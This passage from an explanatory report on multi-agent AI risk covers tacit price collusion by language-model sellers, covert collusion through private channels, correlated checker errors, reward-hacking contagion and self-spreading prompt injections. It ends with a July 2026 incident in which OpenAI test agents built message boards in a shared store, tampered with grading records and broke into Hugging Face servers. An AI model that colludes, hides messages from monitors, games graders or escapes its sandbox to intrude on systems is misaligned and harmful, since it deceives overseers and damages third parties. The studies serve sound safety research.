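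| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. In the Q-learning and five-agent runs, prices never settled, so the table gives the lowest price at the end.

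The last column understates the price rise in larger groups. It compares every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition among more sellers leads to lower prices. The study's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, so those runs ended at least 15% above the competitive level. By the same calculation, prices with four sellers were about 23% above the competitive price for four, much the same rise as with two. Adding sellers beyond three brought prices down, but there is little sign that collusion disappeared.

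Collusion was also harder to disrupt with a newer model. In five runs per condition with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent was short-sighted and 42% when only one could see its rival's prices. Making one seller short-sighted is similar to correcting a single participant in the removal test for distributed agency, and most of the harm remained.

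What the agents can see strongly affects the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly ended up near the competitive price in this market. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods ended up near cost.

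To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a gentler market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Whether the agent named a single price or a range made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the detailed history with a summary lowered prices most. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

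They also found that high prices let a competitor profit by undercutting. In one test, a learning algorithm that could see the language-model agent's price stayed just below it and took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. The language-model agent gave up on high prices after about 200 periods, and prices collapsed. Against several slower algorithms, the agents that saw only summaries earned 71–72% of the profit by undercutting, so a firm can have good commercial reasons to choose an agent that competes.

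No field study has tested any of this yet. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, but Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent to have produced enough public data. The laboratory markets leave out a lot, such as new competitors that enter when prices are high. But the condition that mattered most in the laboratory, sellers being able to see each other's prices, is common in consumer markets because shops have to show prices to customers. I expect tacit collusion where two or three sellers of similar goods all use language-model agents, but I am much less sure about crowded markets with a mixture of software.

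### Why competition law struggles

Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally allows a firm to charge a high price, or to watch a rival's price and respond to it. The two charger shops in the example have made no agreement, so an investigator who searched their emails or their agents' logs would not find one.

The shops' owners might not know that anything was wrong. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks GPT-4 whether using it would lead the merchant to collude with other sellers. The reply is no, yet agents running on GPT-4 did arrive at collusive prices. Customers could therefore pay too much even if every merchant acted in good faith. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that this kind of collusion may be very hard to prosecute, because the businesses may not know what strategy their algorithm has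 learned.

US officials have suggested that ignorance will not be much of a defence. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But his remark concerns how well a company supervises its software, and a prosecutor may still need to show an agreement. Messages like those in the Andon Labs simulation would make an agreement easier to show, although Jurcys and Fenwick point out that when the parties are AI agents, it is hard to establish intent or to draw the line between tacit and explicit collusion.

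One way around the problem is to target the sharing of information between competitors, as the Justice Department did in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues regard their result on unequal data as experimental support for the theory behind the case. The approach is limited because it can restrict a private pool of competitors' data but not the prices that shops display publicly.

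Regulators could also set rules for the agents' instructions. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely more than the cost of the product. But firms that profit from high prices have little incentive to add such an instruction, and a regulator might be unable to verify that they had. Inspecting prompts might not be enough either, because the prompts that Fish and colleagues tested looked innocent, including the one that led to near-monopoly profits. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover how a firm deploys its agent, as well as the model and the prompt.

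### Collusion against the agents' own principal

A company that runs a whole team of agents can inspect all of them, so collusion within the team should be easier to study. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies it in three simulated workplaces. In the first, agents acting for software engineers divide tasks that differ in priority and suit some engineers better than others. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies. In the third, taken from an existing benchmark, assistants arrange meetings. The agents discuss their plans and then act.

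Each workplace has a formula, $F$, that scores the result for the whole team. If $x^*$ is the best set of choices and $x$ is what the agents actually chose, the loss to the joint objective, called regret, is

$$\text{regret} = F(x^*) - F(x)$$

If the best division of tasks scores 100 and the team's division scores 88, the regret is 12. The baseline can also be the team's score under normal conditions, since real teams rarely reach the optimum.

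Regret alone cannot distinguish collusion from incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues also measured who benefits. They calculated how much more reward each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The "coalition advantage" is the average shortfall among agents not suspected of colluding minus the average among the suspects. If the suspects each missed out on 1 point and the others on 5, the advantage is 4. A separate model, GPT-5.4, also read the agents' messages and rated how collusive they looked, from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual human's did.

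The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. Their instructions stayed the same, and nothing hinted that they should collude. Across 19 models, the channel raised the rating of the messages by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it.

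Nakamura and colleagues go further in the paper's abstract, describing most of the models as having a propensity to collude. Eleven of the 19 models gained some advantage, but about half would be expected to do so by chance. The agents' messages can also be read innocently. In one example of "unprompted collusion", an agent privately claims a task that suits it and suggests that its colleague choose another so that they don't duplicate work, much as a good teammate would. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

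The private channel had a larger effect on actions in one model, GPT-4.1-mini. In a test with 50 problems instead of ten, it raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers had picked this model because its earlier result was high, so the finding needs to be replicated.

When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the results were much clearer, and 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Even then, some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". One possible reason is that the other agents had already taken the best tasks. To test this, the researchers let colluding agents running on Kimi K2 act first. These agents still gained little, although better choices were open to them, so poor coordination is the likelier explanation.

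This gap between planning and doing creates a problem for monitoring. A monitor that reads only messages will report plots that do no damage, and one that checks only results will miss agents that tried and failed, and that might succeed after the next model upgrade. (So far the trend is mildly encouraging, since larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.)

Colluders also need the power to change the outcome. In the hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some groups to damage the team's performance even at their own expense. When a group included the agent that controlled supplies, regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.1 to between 0.16 and 0.3. Groups containing only ordinary departments generally did less damage because they had fewer ways to cause it. A company with limited time for oversight should therefore watch the agents that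 others depend on.

Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel of colluding GPT-5.4-mini agents and post any secret deals it found on the public channel. This defence worked well, reducing the coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 paired runs. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so supervising them did not require a more capable one. However, the defence depended on access to the private channel and on the agents not disguising their messages. Other experiments have shown that language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text.

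## How one agent's failure becomes many agents' failure

Agents that collude gain from it, but agents can also fail together when none of them gains. Suppose 30 support agents at a phone company start telling customers that a discontinued tariff is still on sale. One agent may have made the mistake first and written it in the team's shared notes, where the others read it. That would be contagion, in which a behaviour spreads from agents that show it to agents that see it. Or all 30 may run on a model whose training data predates the tariff's withdrawal, so each makes the mistake independently. That would be common-cause failure, in which agents fail together because they share a flaw, without influencing one another.

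In both cases, the manager sees 30 agents giving the same wrong answer, but the remedies differ. Deleting the false note stops the contagion but doesn't fix an outdated model, which would lead even 30 isolated agents to make the same mistake. Updating the model fixes that common cause but leaves the note for the next agent to read.

One way to tell a contagious mistake from a common-cause mistake is to ask a fresh agent the same question without showing it the notes. If it answers correctly, the notes are the more likely source. Timing also helps, because a contagious mistake spreads from one agent to the next, while a common-cause mistake appears in whichever agent a customer asks about the tariff. Many real cases are probably mixed, since copies of one model tend to accept the same false note. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shared both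 a developer and a channel, so similar behaviour among them does not by itself show that they copied one another.

### Three checkers with one blind spot

Companies often guard against mistakes by having several agents check the same work. Suppose three agents inspect every software update and each misses 5% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a fault is

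$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125%, which is one fault in 8,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a flaw that all three share. The shared flaw hides 1% of faults from everyone, and each checker misses another 4% on its own. The chance that all three miss a fault becomes

$$0.01 + 0.04^3 \approx 0.01006$$

or about 1%, some 80 times higher. Each checker still misses 5%, so testing them one at a time would show no difference.

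Adding checkers barely helps. Even with ten, about 1% of faults still get through, because the shared flaw hides the same faults from all of them. Halving the 4% that each checker misses on its own would also change almost nothing, but the company could halve the number of faults that get through by halving the shared 1%.

The failure is also hard to notice, because nobody objects and a manager sees the three approvals they hoped for. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how a shared failure looks like corroboration to anyone watching the agents' outputs.

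### How often language models make the same mistakes

The fifth in this example is invented, but the overlap between real models is large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Some of that difference is expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when the models came from different companies. One possible reason is that accurate models err mainly on trick questions and on questions whose official answer is wrong.

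A panel of models therefore contains fewer opinions than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

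Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

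Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel did far worse than independent judges did in a simulation that accounted for the items' difficulty.

Measuring pairs of models can make a larger group look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail on the same problems. Still, the gap is a statistical counterpart to Spera's proof that a group can be unsafe even when every pair in it passes.

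The obvious remedy is to take the second checker from a different company. Whether that works depends on the checkers' accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the rate at which both would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. For two of the software checkers above, $\rho$ is about 0.19. The first term is then 0.25% and the second about 0.9%, so most of the risk comes from correlated errors. The first term makes up a larger share of the total when the checkers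 are less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). Yet 8.9% of false claims still got past both models in a different-family pair, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. If a checker from another company is less accurate, its additional mistakes can cancel out the benefit of less correlated errors.

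Gradient Institute also recommends checks of a different kind, such as human review and fixed rules, and these results suggest that such checks are a better choice than a second language model. An ordinary program that compares a payment with its invoice can also fail, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. Another partial remedy is to ask each checker about a claim and its opposite. If a checker agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, it has clearly made an error, even without an answer key, but this method misses checkers that are consistently wrong.

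### When a behaviour spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe contagion with a reproduction number, $R$, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is

$$R = \text{contacts} \times \text{chance of passing the behaviour on}$$

If each affected agent is in contact with six others and has a 10% chance of passing the behaviour to each, $R$ is $6 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. On average, one affected agent leads to 0.6 new cases, which lead to 0.36 more, and the outbreak ends after about 2.5 cases, including the first. If the chance is 30%, $R$ is $6 \times 0.3 = 1.8$, and in a large enough group the tenth round of spread alone would produce about 357 new cases.

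The threshold is 1, so a remedy can work without being perfect. Cutting each agent's contacts from six to three brings $R$ down from 1.8 to 0.9, and the behaviour dies out. The same cut would have no effect on a common-cause failure, which needs no contacts at all. (Behaviour can also spread because it wins customers and rivals adopt it to keep up, which is a matter of competition rather than exposure.)

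The chance that one agent will pass a behaviour on to another is hard to predict, but experiments with agents that cheat have begun to measure it.

### Cheating through a shared record

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads, each with its design and predictions fixed before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

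Each agent had a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty. For example, a test might require February 2028 to have 28 days, when it has 29. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass, although its instructions forbade this. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which usually labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

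Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence that only teams received, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team members with an empty record did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated. The first cheats therefore came from a sentence that every team member had read, which makes them a common-cause failure rather than a group effect.

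Contagion came next. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents were reading whatever their teammates had happened to submit, so the problems that tempted one agent may also have tempted the next. But Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which rules out that explanation, and a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. (The 44% is high because these agents had read the sentence about acceptance.)

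Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. A cheat in the record suggests to the next agent that cheating is allowed and shows it how to cheat. Rejecting the cheat removes the suggestion that it is allowed, but the next agent can still see the method. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

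The table shows how several changes affected agents running on gpt-5.6-luna.

| Change to what the agents saw | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note above the accepted cheat saying that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One chat warning about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 15% |
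| A second chat warning | 15% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". A warning had little effect when an honest agent left it as a note in the record instead of in the chat. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without it.

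### From one cheater to a network

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that weren't planted and cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

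That gap probably overstates the contagion. Vaid controlled only the planted cheater's position, and the other cheats arose during the experiment. If a problem tempts every agent, those working on it will tend to cheat and to have neighbours that cheat, even without copying. Some agents did cheat before any of their neighbours had. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that saw an empty record. The steady rise from round to round is better evidence of spread than the 44% figure.

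The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Yet in a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. The agents in the networks never saw a cheat labelled as accepted, which may be why their cheating did not carry over. Either way, clearing an agent's memory between tasks seems an easy precaution.

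Contagion also depends heavily on the model. All five OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

### Which models copy, and what happens when the source leaves

Anthropic's models can pick up cheating from other models, and in one study they did so more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on coding tasks with a flawed grader until the models learned to cheat, then gave their passing solutions to other models as examples. After seeing five solutions from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1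 Pro in 73%, Claude Opus 5 in 16%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%.

The two studies used different versions of the models and different kinds of cheat. The cheat that spread best in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a configuration file that looked like ordinary testing equipment, so a model might adopt it without recognising it as a cheat. GPT-5.5 also became more likely to cheat when it could try again. After receiving error messages, it cheated on about 15% to 25% of the tasks it had failed at first. A company therefore can't rely on a single ranking to choose a safe model, and would have to test models with the tasks and shared files they will use.

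Cheating also spread in other ways. Some models copied cheats from a shared memory of past work. When Hu and colleagues had a cheating agent write plans instead of code, honest coders sometimes carried out the cheat in the plan, and this happened with every model tested as a coder.

They also give the reproduction number a form that suits coding agents:

$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Each agent reads $k$ earlier solutions that passed the tests. Here $\theta$ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and $u$ is the chance that it solves the task when none of them is. Suppose an agent reads five solutions and has a 10% chance of cheating when one of them is a cheat. On easy tasks that it solves 90% of the time, $R$ is about 0.56, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. On hard tasks that it solves 30% of the time, $R$ is about 1.67 and the cheating grows. The formula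 describes only the early stage, when cheats are rare, and assumes that agents never cheat without an example.

Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent learned from the one before, and only the first had been trained to cheat. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks. But on hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one type of cheat became more common along the chain. Code comments defending the cheat also became more numerous and more persuasive.

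Once this kind of contagion is under way, it passes the removal test for distributed agency. Removing the first cheater early would prevent the harm, but removing it later changes nothing, and none of the agents that spread the cheat directs the others. Common-cause failure is closer to a single-actor threat, because one correction to the shared model can fix every agent at once.

### Conventions that nobody chose

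Agents can also come to agree by copying one another, even on matters with no right answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

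Some letters won more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose each letter about half the time on their first turn. The bias appeared in how they reacted to mixed results. After one history of mismatches, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent's first choice alone would miss this bias, because it appears only after the agent has interacted with others.

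A committed minority can overturn a convention by sticking to an alternative whatever the other agents do. The minority needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted.

Larger groups can reach agreement too. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, repeatedly showed an agent everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and asked it to choose again. They describe the agent's response with the formula

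$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $P(m)$ is the chance of choosing the first option, $m$ is that option's lead as a fraction of the group, and $\beta$ is the pull of the majority. Take a group split 60 to 40, so that $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent chooses the leading option about 60% of the time, and the lead stays roughly where it was. If $\beta$ is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the lead grows. So $\beta$ has a threshold at 1 for much the same reason as the reproduction number: above it, a small lead produces a larger one.

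Full agreement needs a stronger pull than that, and for most models the pull weakened as groups grew. Groups running on Llama 3 70B stopped reaching agreement at around 30 agents and those on GPT-4o at around 80, while those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to models having trouble seeing a weak majority in a long list, though they recognise a strong one in a list of any length. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

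Conformity becomes a safety problem when it overrides the agents' own leanings. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of real opinions. On one question about gender, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion also moved a group to that other side, and the group stayed there after those agents had left. The remaining agents had no memory of them but could still see the majority they had created.

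These results are less alarming than the title suggests. "Misalignment" here means that a group holds the opposite of its usual opinion, even if that opinion is harmless. Thirty-five stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones are also a large minority. When the topic was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change, so a strong enough individual leaning protects the group. But tests on small groups may not predict how a large group will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the effect of group size on collective bias is non-linear and differs between models.

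### Self-spreading prompts

In the cases so far, agents pass on a behaviour as a by-product of their work. An attacker can also write text designed to spread from agent to agent. A prompt injection is text, in an email for example, that an agent treats as an instruction although it does not come from the agent's principal. A self-spreading prompt injection also gets the agent to copy the text to other agents, much as a computer worm copies itself between machines. Researchers have demonstrated several versions in test systems over the past few years. Some relied on shared memories that stored incoming text word for word, so the attacker did not have to persuade the agents of anything.

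The threat is still mostly experimental. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered self-spreading prompt injections in simulated environments. Agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

Ideas can also spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and the drive to spread it. In one run, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted whale welfare as a cause and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful beliefs spread less easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also seldom reached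 the whole team if the first agent could message only one other agent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", partly because a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave it almost complete immunity. They caution that larger and more capable groups may test such protections more severely, because more infectious versions would have more chances to evolve.

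## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents, each alone in its own sandbox, when some of them found a way to exchange messages. Within days, hundreds of them had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in most of the experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents, nobody had planted the first cheat or belief.

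Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an "autonomous AI agent system" of unknown origin. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted one observer who wanted to know whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking. Later investigations found several coordinators but no agent in command of the rest.

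Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the other account with two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

### Impossible tasks and a shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal store from which agents could install software packages.

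Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of cases the named flaw cannot yield the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, which may partly explain the difference.

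Agents had already used the package store to communicate. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. By late May agents were also using it to share ways of reaching the internet.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026).

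Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased the board. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, which still shared a store.

### A request for help

On 8 July, an agent discovered that it could create folders in the rebuilt store and that other agents could see the folders' names. Seven hours later, after concluding that the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal its flag, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Greenblatt's team found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of that first message.

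The agent did not know that others had done the same thing. OpenAI had erased the old board, and the agent had not noticed another that agents had started about five hours earlier in a different part of the store. But its idea was not fully independent. OpenAI had trained the agent's model while the old board was active, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels.

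The founder of the new board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the flaw. Others chose similar names. Messages began with "zz" because the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. A word for the type of message, such as ASK or ANSWER, came next, often followed by the names of the sender and the recipient. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

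Some conventions arose more than once before they spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent made a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A later agent saw such a mailbox and copied it, and the copy collected 124 entries. The repeated invention seems to have had a common cause, since similar models faced the same clutter, but the later agent's copying was contagion.

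The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could write HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and the "owner" of a piece of work was responsible for it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, nineteen agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so that readers could check who wrote them. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

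### From separate tasks to a common aim

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how each agent had got its flag. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

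Because of their mistake, agents with different tasks shared the aim of finding a general way to make a cheat look legitimate. Some also altered the records of their own work to deceive the automated grader. OpenAI quotes one agent as observing that its task had been a hacking challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but was allowed much more computing time. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The new agent became the board's chief organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. Greenblatt's team estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser.

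Some experiments were likely to ruin the score of the agent that ran them, so the organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced a risky test, promised to report back and never did, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it. When another agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, a recruiter argued that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The agent's last recorded reasoning on the matter was that it would keep its promise. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it did not want to risk failing its task.

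Greenblatt and the METR investigators think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have. One reason is that OpenAI shut each agent down after it submitted its work, so a lone agent could not learn from what happened next. An agent on the board could arrange for the others to learn from it. Even so, the agents had not found their general method by 13 July, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

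### The attack

The founder also prompted the search that led to Hugging Face. On 9 July it found a restricted dataset there that might contain other agents' attempts at similar tasks, and it asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day an agent called 38148c found and posted working logins that people had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent did the same and published instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in.

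That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the main coordinators of the attack, assigning other agents to separate "lanes". According to OpenAI, the agents used exposed logins and previously unknown software flaws to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

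About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part. Among the 533 that were on the board during this period and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have joined only briefly. The overall share is lower, presumably because some agents finished before the attack or arrived after it.

Greenblatt's team had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

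| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Logins or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
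| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined without orders because they expected the attack to help with the aim they already shared.

These reasons are also more varied than the first explanations suggested. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. *Deviant Machines* (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's view that an agent was looking for the answers with METR's finding that most agents were curious about the grader. The two motives overlap because records of other attempts could contain both answers and clues about grading.

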